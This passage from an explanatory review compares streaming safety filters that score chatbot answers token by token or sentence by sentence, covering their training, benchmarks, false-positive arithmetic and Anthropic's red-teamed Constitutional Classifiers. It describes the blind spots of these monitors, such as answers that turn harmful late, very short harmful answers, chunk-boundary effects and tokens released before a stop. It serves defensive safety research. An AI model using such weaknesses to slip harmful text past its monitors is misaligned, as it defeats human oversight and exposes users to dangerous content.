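The monitor counts harmful tokens anywhere in the answer and never lowers the count, so a long answer is more likely to be stopped by mistake. Suppose one harmless token in 1,000 scores too high, at random. With *k* = 3, the monitor would wrongly stop about 8% of harmless 1,000-token answers and 88% of harmless 5,000-token answers. Real errors aren't random, so these figures are only illustrative, but an operator whose chatbot writes long reports would need to account for their length when choosing *k*.

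Training the monitor requires a label for every token. Li and colleagues first tried comparing how likely an uncensored model and its safety-trained version were to write each word. They also asked a strong language model to mark the harmful words, but neither method gave reasonable labels. They then had a language model label each sentence, and marked content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and everything else as harmless.

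These labels are crude. If "Pour the water into a clean glass" appears in a harmful sentence of a poison recipe, "pour", "water", "clean" and "glass" all count as harmful. The monitor can't learn much from such words on their own, so it has to use the context.

To help with this, Li and colleagues trained a second scorer alongside the first. It judges the whole answer from its last token, and both scorers use the same internal representation of the text, so what the model learns about complete answers can also improve the token scores. Training minimises a combined error, or loss:

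*L* = α × *L*(tokens) + (1 − α) × *L*(whole answer) + β × *L*(logic)

The first two terms penalise wrong token scores and wrong whole-answer scores, and α and β set how much each term counts. The third term penalises disagreement between the two scorers. If *h* is the whole-answer score and *m* is the highest token score, it is:

*L*(logic) = −log(1 − *h* + *h* × *m*)

When *h* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. If *m* rises to 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. The penalty therefore trains the monitor to treat a harmful answer as containing at least one harmful token.

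Li and colleagues also want a harmless answer to contain no harmful tokens. The logic term does little to enforce this. With *h* at 0.1 and *m* at 0.9, the penalty is only 0.01. The token labels enforce it instead, by marking every word of a harmless answer as harmless. After training, the developers remove the whole-answer scorer and use only the token scores.

### Finding the first unsafe token

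Qwen3Guard-Stream looks for the point at which an answer becomes unsafe. Its developers, the group behind Alibaba's Qwen language models, describe it in a report (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). They found this point in each harmful training answer as follows:

1. Cut the answer off after token *i* and have several language models continue it, which gives a number of different endings.
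2. Have a whole-answer filter judge each completed version. Token *i* becomes a candidate if at least 85% of the versions are unsafe or "controversial", a label for text that some services would allow and others wouldn't.
3. Have a large language model judge the text up to token *i* on its own, with instructions not to guess what comes next.
4. Take the first token that passes both tests as the boundary. Label everything before it safe, and give that token and everything after it the label of the whole answer.

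The Qwen Team chose a threshold of 85% because it agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments. With 20 endings, at least 17 would have to be unsafe or controversial to meet it.

The second judge is needed because sampled endings can make a harmless word look like the boundary where an answer becomes harmful. If someone asks for bomb instructions and the answer begins with "Sure", nearly every ending may be harmful even though "Sure" is not. The second judge is given only that word, so it rejects it as the boundary.

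This sampling happens before anyone uses the filter. In use, Qwen3Guard-Stream reads each token once and estimates the probability that the text is safe, controversial or unsafe. A separate part of the same model judges the user's request. The operator decides whether controversial text counts as unsafe.

The filter stops an answer only after two flagged tokens in a row, so one stray score isn't enough. If "chlorine" scores above the threshold in the bleach answer but "gas" doesn't, the answer continues, and another isolated flag 50 words later won't stop it either. This rule is less likely than a running count to stop a long answer by mistake. But it offers less protection than it seems to, because neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context, and whatever caused a false flag on one may well cause another on the next.

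The exact point where an answer becomes unsafe also depends partly on how people label it. The Qwen Team noted that people rarely agree on which token makes an answer unsafe, so annotators marked the first unsafe sentence instead for the timing tests.

### Forecasting the rest of the answer

A filter that acts only once text becomes unsafe may let the user read the start of something dangerous. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, give the example "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions and so may pass a filter that looks for the first unsafe token. Their filter, StreamGuard, instead estimates how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be.

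The training procedure again samples endings, but it uses the average as the target instead of a yes-or-no label:

target score = (harmfulness of ending 1 + … + harmfulness of ending *M*) ÷ *M*

Kavumba and colleagues sampled four endings from each of four language models, so *M* was 16. A whole-answer filter from the Qwen family then scored each ending's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score from the request and the text so far. If 12 endings were fully harmful and the other four harmless, the target was 0.75. At the last token, there was nothing left to forecast, so StreamGuard learned the answer's actual label.

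Sampling takes a lot of computation, so the researchers calculated targets for many points near the start of long answers and fewer later on. They could reuse the targets to train filters based on other language models, even ones that divide text into different tokens, because each target is tied to a stretch of text rather than a token's position.

StreamGuard doesn't sample endings in use. Kavumba and colleagues gave it the same rule of two flags in a row. Suppose 9 of 16 endings would add dangerous details after "chlorine" in the bleach answer, and 10 of 16 would after "gas". A filter that predicts these shares correctly gives scores of 0.56 and 0.63, so it flags both words and stops the answer at "gas". It does this even though the chatbot was going to write one of the harmless endings, because the scores only estimate how many endings would be harmful, not which one the chatbot will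 write.

Even an accurate forecast can produce false positives. If 0.63 is the correct probability that an answer will end up harmful, about 37% of the answers that reach that score would have ended harmlessly. A higher threshold would stop fewer of these harmless answers, but it would also lose some of the early warning that makes forecasting attractive.

The forecast also depends on which models generated the endings. Kavumba and colleagues warn against using models that refuse too often, because they make openings look safer than they are, or models that turn every opening into something harmful. But the sampled endings come from models other than the chatbot that the filter will protect. If that chatbot nearly always corrects itself after a bad start, the filter will overestimate the danger.

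### Holding back one sentence at a time

SentGuard, the filter from Yu and colleagues, checks the answer at the end of each sentence. It estimates the probability that the text so far is unsafe and blocks the sentence if the estimate reaches a threshold.

The filter checks each sentence before the user sees it. While it checks the first sentence, the model writes the second into a hidden buffer. If the first sentence passes, the user sees it, and the filter checks the second once it is complete. The display therefore runs about one sentence behind the model.

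Yu and colleagues estimated the cost from simulated answers of 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds for each check:

| Method | Added delay by the end of the answer |
|---|---|
| One check after the whole answer | 36 ms |
| Pause the model for a check after each chunk | 576 ms |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next, at 20 to 160 tokens a second | 36 ms |
| The same, at 320 tokens a second | 102.5 ms |

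At 160 tokens a second, the model needs 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token chunk. The filter finishes checking each chunk before the next is ready, so only the final check adds any delay. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes about 31 milliseconds, and the filter falls slightly behind with each one.

These figures leave out the initial wait. At 20 tokens a second, the first ten-token chunk takes half a second to generate, and the user sees nothing until it has also been checked. The simulation also used short chunks. SentGuard divides text at punctuation marks, so a long sentence or a block of code could stay hidden for much longer.

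To train the filter, Yu and colleagues assembled 62,000 complete and partial conversations. They cut answers off at the ends of sentences and labeled each opening by what it contained so far. In harmful answers, they took more openings from around the first unsafe sentence, where the filter most needs to notice a change. Training began with complete answers and then combined them with openings:

*L* = *L*(complete answers) + λ × *L*(openings)

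With λ set to 4, the openings get more weight. On one benchmark, this second stage raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

The filter waits for the first full stop in the bleach answer so that it can judge a complete statement instead of the word "chlorine". If the answer's four sentences score 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the user sees all of them, each slightly late. If the first sentence scored 0.60 instead, the user would see nothing.

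### Filters that judge only the request

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that nearly every harmful answer in typical datasets is harmful from its first token. A streaming filter can therefore do well in tests by judging the request, without using the answer. Such a filter would miss an answer that becomes dangerous in its tenth paragraph, and would stop a sensible reply to an alarming question.

In the dataset that Li and colleagues built, only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers came from harmless requests. A filter that labelled every answer to a harmful request as harmful, and every other answer as harmless, would be right about 79% of the time without reading any answers. This shortcut would misclassify 6,091 harmless answers to harmful requests, so a monitor has to use the text of the answers to classify those correctly. Yu and colleagues collected safe and unsafe answers to similar requests,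 which should also make the shortcut less useful.

A filter can also make the mistake of reacting to vocabulary. *HaloGuard 2.0* notes that harmful and harmless answers about weapons, drugs or self-harm share many words. A filter that learns only those words will therefore interrupt legitimate answers on these subjects.

### Reading the chatbot's internal activations

The filters described so far use a separate model to read the chatbot's text. Another approach uses the chatbot's own activations, the numbers it computes for each token to choose the next one. *AERIC* (2026) calls a monitor "same-pass" if it uses only numbers the chatbot has already computed, without running the chatbot again or running another model.

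A linear probe is the simplest monitor of this kind. Researchers originally used probes to find out what information a model's internal states contained, and later turned them into safety monitors, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start from this formula:

P(harmful) at token *t* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

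Here *a* is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* contains a learned weight for each activation, and *b* is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ then converts this score, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1.

Running a probe takes very little computing power. The researchers estimate that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic therefore used a probe to check every conversation and sent only the suspicious ones to a slower classifier.

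A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, so the probe was trained on raw scores averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2. The score of 8 alone would mean a probability of more than 99.9% that the text is harmful. The average is −1.4, which means a probability of about 20%, so the probe doesn't flag the text. In use, the probe instead relies on a moving average that combines each new score with the previous average, because the software then has to store only one number.

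The training data had one label for each complete exchange between a user and the chatbot. This creates a problem when two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, because it appears once with a harmful label and once with a harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving each position in the answer a different weight in the loss:

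weight at token *t* = exp(*z*(*t*) ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(*z* ÷ τ) over all positions

Here *z* is the averaged raw score, and τ, set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. A position with a score of 2 then counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −3. The loss barely penalizes the probe for giving the harmless paragraph a low score, even when the answer later turns harmful. It heavily penalizes a high score anywhere in a harmless answer, which makes sense because one false alarm is enough to stop the whole answer.

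Kavumba and colleagues point out that a company can use a probe only if it has access to the chatbot's activations, and that a probe trained on one model doesn't simply transfer to another. A filter that reads text doesn't need that access, so it can work with a chatbot that the company only rents.

### Streaming without token labels

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reads activations, but from a filter that judges whole answers, not from the chatbot. The researchers reasoned that a filter that can judge a finished answer well must have detected evidence along the way, and they set out to read that evidence as it appears.

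Researchers have used a sparse autoencoder, a program that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than raw activations. One might respond to descriptions of violence and another to private addresses.

To find the useful features, they compared safe and unsafe examples, recording the highest value that each feature reached on any token. They then calculated a score for each feature:

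feature score = (average in unsafe examples − average in safe examples) ÷ (standard deviation in unsafe examples + standard deviation in safe examples)

A feature that averages 4 in unsafe examples and 1 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, scores 1.5. A feature with the same averages but more variation scores lower, because it is a less reliable sign of unsafe text. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. For each new token, it multiplies each feature's current value by that feature's score and adds the results. It stops the answer if the total exceeds the threshold.

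This method needs labels for whole examples but not for individual tokens, and an operator can adapt it to a new rule by selecting features again. Fang and colleagues call it training-free because it can use autoencoders that others have already published. However, they also mention training an autoencoder on the Qwen whole-answer filter in their experiments, so not everything they did was training-free.

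NExT-Guard criticises filters trained on token labels for reacting to isolated keywords. Its own method may have the same problem, since it selects features by their highest value on a single token. A feature could respond to the subject of poison rather than to instructions for making it. In the paper's examples, the features respond to risky phrases and stay inactive elsewhere, but these are only a few selected cases.

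### Why the check must come before release

Even a perfect score comes too late if the user has already received the text. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, demonstrates this with a much simpler filter that blocks an answer once two listed patterns have both appeared in it. In the example, the patterns are the whole words "color" and "shape", and the answer arrives in four chunks:

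| Chunk | Text so far | "color" found? | "shape" found? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | Yes, for now | No | Release |
| "s " | colors | No | No | Release |
| "color " | colors color | Yes | No | Release |
| "shape" | colors color shape | Yes | Yes, for now | Withhold |

The first match disappears because the next chunk turns "color" into "colors". The third chunk ends with a space, which confirms that "color" is a complete word. The fourth chunk completes the forbidden pair, so the filter withholds it. If the software had sent each chunk before checking it, the user would already have received "shape" when the filter found the pair. With a real recipe, the last chunk might contain the only missing quantity.

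Frost's filter checks only the text it has received, so the result can depend on how the text is divided. If the next chunk had been "s", the answer would have said "shapes" and broken no rule, but the filter would already have stopped it. If "shapes" had arrived in one piece, the filter would have let it through. Frost shows that the software applies its rule exactly, but does not claim that a list of patterns catches harmful text in general.

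AWS's default mode checks text before showing it to the user, which is safer than showing it first. A filter that scores every token can do the same with little delay. Kavumba and colleagues found that the filters they tested took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than a chatbot with 8 billion parameters took to write a token.

Holding back only the newest token can still let flagged tokens reach the user. If a filter stops the answer after two flags in a row, the user already has the first flagged token when the second triggers the stop. With the Streaming Content Monitor and *k* = 3, the user already has two when the third triggers it. SentGuard's buffer withholds the whole sentence, but it can't take back earlier sentences that looked harmless until the latest one gave them a dangerous meaning.

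## Is stopping an answer midway as accurate as reading all of it?

Filters designed for streaming are nearly as accurate as filters that read the whole answer, usually scoring two or three F1 points lower on standard benchmarks of labeled answers. Running a whole-answer filter on unfinished text works much worse, because it stops many harmless answers. However, the harmful answers in these benchmarks usually turn harmful almost immediately, so the scores are weak evidence of how well filters catch answers that turn harmful late.

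### Two versions of the same filter

Qwen3Guard offers the closest comparison, because its developers made a whole-answer version and a streaming version from the same family of language models and tested both on the same answers. These are the average F1 scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, with the size of each filter in billions of parameters:

| Size | English, whole | English, streaming | Chinese, whole | Chinese, streaming | Multilingual, whole | Multilingual, streaming |
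|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 | 84.9 | 81.9 | 74.2 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 83.7 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 84.9 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| 8 | 83.9 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 77.6 | 75.8 |

The developers describe the loss as around two points, but in this table it ranges from 1.8 to 3.6. Some of the loss may come from differences in design and training rather than from seeing less text.

The loss also varies between benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter streaming version scored 0.7 points lower than its whole-answer counterpart on BeaverTails and 5.9 points lower on SafeRLHF. On answers that included a model's reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter streaming version scored slightly higher than its counterpart (85.4 against 84.0).

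These averages flatter both versions, because the developers counted "controversial" text as safe or unsafe depending on which gave the better score on each benchmark. An operator has to choose one setting in advance. Kavumba and colleagues list the scores with controversial text always counted as unsafe, which allows a comparison with other filters on the same six English benchmarks:

| Filter | Parameters | What it reads | Average F1 |
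|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Whole answer | 83.6 |
| *HaloGuard 2.0* | 0.8 billion | Answer as it is generated | 83.6 |
| StreamGuard (Kavumba and colleagues) | 8 billion | Answer as it is generated | 81.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | Answer as it is generated | 81.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Answer as it is generated | 80.4 |

The second row suggests that a streaming filter can match a whole-answer filter ten times its size. The streaming filter's developers chose its stopping rule using the same six benchmarks it was scored on, which could have inflated the score. When they chose the rule using half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half, the score fell only to 83.3.

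Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard, which reads the internal features of a whole-answer filter, averaged 84.3 on three benchmarks of answers, while the best whole-answer filter averaged 78.0. But nearly all of this lead comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and no other filter scored above 64. On the other two benchmarks, NExT-Guard averaged 82.1, against 85.0 for the whole-answer filter whose features it reads. I would want to see the SafeRLHF result repeated before concluding that a filter can be more accurate when it reads less of the answer.

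### Using a whole-answer filter on unfinished text

Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy a whole-answer classifier with 7 billion parameters loses on unfinished text, and compared it with their Streaming Content Monitor, which is the same size:

| Filter | Harmless answers stopped | Harmful answers missed | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer classifier, complete answers | 6.7% | 7.7% | 92.8 |
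| Same classifier, unfinished answers | 36.8% | 1.6% | 78.6 |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 2.3% | 2.8% | 97.5 |

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting harmful answers and one for recognising harmless ones. It can't be compared directly with the scores in the previous section.

The classifier missed fewer harmful answers when it checked unfinished text, because each check was another chance to catch them. Its score fell only because of false positives. It stopped more than a third of harmless answers, even though Li and colleagues had used separate data to choose the best number of flags, up to ten, to require before stopping an answer.

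On this dataset, monitoring an answer as it was written was about as accurate as classifying the complete answer. The best monitor of any size scored 97.9, and a whole-answer classifier with 1.5 billion parameters scored 98.2. The monitor looks better in the table because the table uses a larger whole-answer classifier, which was unusually weak.

### Why repeated checks raise false positives

Even a tiny error rate adds up over a long answer. Suppose that each check wrongly flags harmless text 0.1% of the time, that the errors are independent and that one flag is enough to stop the answer. The chance that a filter stops a harmless answer of 500 tokens is then:

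1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

Under these assumptions, requiring two flags in a row makes the filter much less likely to stop harmless answers. The chance that both tokens in a neighbouring pair are wrongly flagged is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A 500-token answer contains 499 such pairs, so the filter would stop about 0.05% of harmless answers.

Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Suppose the overall error rate is still 0.1%, but after one false flag the next token has a 50% chance of being falsely flagged too. A filter that stops at the first flag would then stop about 22% of harmless answers, fewer than with independent errors, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer answers. A filter that requires two flags in a row would stop about 12%, more than 200 times as many as with independent errors.

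False positives cluster by subject. A filter may flag a harmless essay on chemical weapons twenty times and never flag a soup recipe, however long. Operators therefore can't predict the false positive rate from the number of checks alone and have to measure it on complete streams of text.

Yu and colleagues did this with StreamSafe, a test set of 683 safe and 517 unsafe answers that include the model's reasoning. They first gave each filter the complete answer, then ran it again after every "sentence" and counted a safe answer as a false positive if the filter flagged it at any point:

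| Filter | F1 on complete answers | Safe answers flagged during streaming |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard (Yu and colleagues' filter) | 98.7 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5, asked to judge safety | 95.8 | 7.4% |
| WildGuard | 95.4 | 45.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, whole-answer version | 95.3 | 45.4% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 91.8 | 59.4% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 91.0 | 27.1% |

SentGuard's 4.8% follows from its average over five benchmarks and its results on the other four.

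A good score on complete answers doesn't show that a filter is safe to run on fragments. Qwen3Guard's F1 of 95.3 on complete answers means it flagged at most 51 of the 683 safe ones, or 7.5%, but it flagged 310 during streaming. GPT-5.5 had almost the same F1 and flagged only 50 during streaming, partly because it reacted more slowly. It caught 31% of unsafe answers within two "sentences", compared with 52% for Qwen3Guard.

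StreamSafe was the hardest of the five benchmarks for Qwen3Guard, possibly in part because a model can reason about a dangerous request at length before deciding to refuse it. On the other four, repeated checks flagged between 5% and 20% of safe answers. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged 12.6% of the safe answers in StreamSafe, far fewer than the whole-answer version.

### How many flags to wait for

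Li and colleagues measured how the Streaming Content Monitor's accuracy changes with *k*, the number of harmful tokens it waits for. As *k* increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Given the mix of answers in their dataset, those figures mean roughly this:

| Setting | Harmful answers missed, per 1,000 | Harmless answers stopped, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
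| Lowest *k* | 10 | 149 |
| Highest *k* | 90 | 15 |

A higher *k* therefore prevents 134 false positives per 1,000 harmless answers but lets through 80 more of every 1,000 harmful ones. A higher *k* is more attractive when harmful answers are rare, and they would be a much smaller share of most chatbots' output than the 44% in the dataset. An operator might still prefer a lower *k* if the harmful answers contain instructions for making a nerve agent.

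Waiting for more flags can also miss short harmful answers. If someone asks whether two drugs are safe to combine, a dangerous answer could be the single word "Yes", and a filter that needs several flagged tokens can't stop it. *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that such failures hardly affect average scores, because very short harmful answers are rare in most test sets. To catch these answers, its filter stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two consecutive tokens both score at least 0.70.

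Developers can make a similar trade-off during training. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the most harmful of the sampled endings instead of the average, the share of unsafe answers it missed fell from 4.9% to 3.8%. However, its false positive rate on a set of harmless answers with alarming vocabulary rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

### How early do the filters stop?

Qwen3Guard's developers tested how soon it flagged unsafe content in 813 answers without reasoning and 569 with it, excluding answers where annotators disagreed about which sentence was the first unsafe one. In nearly 86% of the answers without reasoning, the filter's first flag fell within that sentence. Answers with reasoning were harder, and the filter detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

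Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 answers but counted a stop as on time if it came at any point before the end of the marked sentence. The last column of this table shows how often each filter flagged the harmless answers with alarming vocabulary:

| Filter | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
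| Qwen3Guard streaming, 8 billion | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 0.3 billion | 91.3% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 11.6% |

StreamGuard stopped about 753 of the 813 answers on time, 20 late and 40 not at all. A stop at the last word of a dangerous sentence counts as on time, so the user may still have seen harmful text.

The smallest filter did about as well on timing as one more than 25 times its size, but it wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless answers. The timing test can't reveal these false alarms because all 813 answers are unsafe, so a filter that stopped every answer at the second word would score 100% on time.

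SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two "sentences", averaged over five benchmarks, and flagged 7.41% of safe answers. The false positive rate ranged from 4.5% to 15.2% across the benchmarks. Yu and colleagues split the text at commas as well as full stops, so a "sentence" was about ten tokens long. They also counted from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm began. Catching an answer within two sentences therefore means stopping it within about 20 tokens, whether or not it has become harmful by then.

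The share of an answer that a filter reads before stopping can also mislead as a measure of speed, because it depends on the answer's length. SentGuard read 27% of the text of unsafe answers on BeaverTails and under 5% on a benchmark called WildGuardTest, where the answers are much longer. The number of tokens saved suggests that it stopped after roughly 16 to 23 tokens on all five benchmarks.

The Streaming Content Monitor read 18% of a harmful answer on average. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of the text and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful answers in its dataset average 416 words, and 18% of that is about 75 words, enough for a first step or a list of ingredients. The monitor has to read harmless answers to the end.

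A filter that stops an answer early isn't necessarily accurate. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers and found that the Streaming Content Monitor and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard tended to stop before that token. They attribute this to overreaction to keywords. The filters may instead have correctly predicted the unsafe text, which is what StreamGuard's developers want a filter to do. Testing the same filters on harmless answers with similar openings would help show which explanation is right.

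### Weaknesses of the benchmarks

The marked sentence comes first in 91% of the 813 answers in the timing test. Only the other 73 or so test whether a filter can wait through a harmless opening and then react, which is the main task that a streaming filter must do and a check on the request can't.

*HaloGuard 2.0* tested whether a filter judges the answer or only the request, using pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. A filter that judges only the request gives both answers the same verdict, so it gets half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs. After ordinary training, the developers' filter judged both answers correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs, despite an average F1 of 72.8 on the standard benchmarks. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in its training data, 98% were harmful from the first token.

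The developers then trained the filter further on 106,043 answers written to target its mistakes. About half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. Averaging the weights of the original and retrained filters raised the F1 to 83.6 and reduced false positives by 38%. This suggests that judging the request had made the filter less accurate, even on benchmarks that partly reward doing so.

FineHarm, the dataset behind the Streaming Content Monitor, has a different weakness. Li and colleagues kept a harmless answer only if a language model had labeled every sentence in it harmless. Of the 29,564 harmless answers they collected, 16,245 remained in the final dataset. This rule removes answers that are harmless overall but contain an alarming sentence, such as a history lesson that describes a poisoning. A streaming filter is most likely to stop those answers by mistake, so the monitor's false positive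 rate is probably higher than 2.3% in ordinary use.

Many of FineHarm's labels also come from other classifiers. Li and colleagues labelled the answers they generated themselves by a majority vote of Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and LlamaGuard. If all three miss the same kind of harm, a filter that also misses it is marked correct. StreamGuard has a related limitation because it was trained on endings scored by the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard and may have learned that model's mistakes.

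Filters also tend to do best on data like their training data. The Streaming Content Monitor had an F1 of 97.2 for harmful answers on FineHarm but averaged 74.5 when Fang and colleagues tested it on three other benchmarks. Most of that drop probably reflects harder or differently labeled tests, since the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard averaged only 77.7 on the same three. The difference of about three points between the two filters is close to that between Qwen3Guard's own two versions. SentGuard was trained on the training portion of StreamSafe, which gives it an advantage over the other filters in that comparison, although it also did well on benchmarks from other groups.

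Even scores on a benchmark with the same name may not be comparable. Yu and colleagues give the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard an F1 of 93.2 on SafeRLHF, while Qwen3Guard's developers report 70.5. The two groups may have used different samples or converted the original labels differently. This gap of about 23 points is far larger than any of the differences between streaming and whole-answer versions, so comparisons are useful only when one group has run both filters on the same data.

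Newer tests try to measure timing more directly. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, argues that labels for whole answers can't show when harm begins, and that FineHarm's word labels are based only on rules of thumb. It introduces SingStreamBench, which tests whether a filter leaves a harmless opening unflagged and then quickly flags the text once it becomes unsafe. The team also develops a streaming filter, so results from other groups' filters will test the benchmark better.

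## What have filters on live chatbots shown?

Filters on live chatbots now need little enough computation to run on every conversation. Anthropic's 2026 design flagged only about one request in 2,000 in a trial on real traffic. People paid to defeat such filters have found few serious failures, too few to show which design is strongest. Benchmarks can't show how often a filter would flag ordinary traffic or which design best resists attack, because they contain far more harmful answers than ordinary traffic does and usually nobody is attacking the filter.

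### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues), which describes a chatbot with two filters. An input filter reads the request, and a streaming filter scores the answer at every token and stops it if a score passes the threshold. The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language. For example, it allows explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote examples of allowed and forbidden text to train the filters, so Anthropic could adapt them to a new danger by editing the rules and generating more examples.

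The paper covers three versions, and its best-known results come from different ones:

| Version | Effect on ordinary traffic | Test of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Refused about 44% | An estimated 4,720 hours of attacks by people |
| Improved filters, same subjects | Wrongly refused about 1.7% | A sample of queries from those attacks |
| Improved filters, chemical weapons only | Raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points | Automated attacks, of which it stopped over 95% |

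The last version also increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. Anthropic measured the rise in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations, so the increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to about 19 extra refusals, a small number for estimating the rate across millions of users.

Only the prototype faced red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the filter. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported methods got answers to all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail of one from an unguarded model. But the prototype refused 44% of traffic, which would make a chatbot hardly usable. The result therefore shows what a very strict filter can do, and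 it can't be combined with the 0.38-point figure.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the attackers' queries while adding the safeguards one at a time. When the model relied only on its training to refuse, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input filter cut that to 2%, and adding the streaming filter as well cut it to 0.5%. The input filter, which acts before the model writes anything, therefore stopped most of the attacks that got past the model's training, and the streaming filter stopped about three-quarters of the rest. The streaming filter might also have stopped many of the attacks the input filter caught if the researchers had added it first.

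### Reading the request and the answer together

The 2025 streaming filter read the answer without the request, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless on their own. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of filters with a single classifier that checks the request first, then reads the answer alongside it, a batch of tokens at a time. The new classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair.

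To reduce the computing needed, Cunningham and colleagues put a lightweight check in front, which passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. A false positive at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't interrupt anyone. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, with a first stage that only detects whether the topic is dangerous.

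| | Older pair | Single classifier | Two classifiers in sequence | Probe, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Computing cost (older pair = 100) | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Production traffic flagged | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
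| Failures per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The final system uses less than a fortieth of the computation that the single classifier does. If the older pair added about 24% to the computation needed to run the chatbot, as the 2025 filters did, the final system would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the older design used different models in the two papers.

The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, beginning on 1 December 2025, in which the system counted flags without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues' table puts the older design at 0.073%, so the flag rate fell by about a third, though both intermediate designs flagged less than the final one. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which suggests an almost eightfold improvement, but the 0.38% came from other filters with other thresholds, on a different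 sample of conversations. A low flag rate also doesn't show that the flags are correct, since very few users ask for help with weapons. The large and well-supported gain is in the cost of running the filters.

### How much can two failures prove?

Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious failure if one method gets answers to at least six of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. They look for methods that work on most questions because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6%. The model treats the steps as independent, which overstates the filter's protection, because a method that works on one question is more likely to work on the next.

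The single classifier had half the failure rate of the older pair, with two failures in 226,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000, but that difference rests on only two failures. If the two designs were equally strong, the newer one would still have two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time by chance. The results are compatible with true rates of about 0.1 to 3.2 failures per 100,000 queries for the single classifier and 1.0 to 3.2 for the older pair.

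The evidence looks better when the three newer designs are pooled. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no stronger than the older pair, a result that low or lower would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. But even this calculation treats queries as independent. One person may send thousands while working on a single idea, so the data provide less evidence than the same number of independent queries would.

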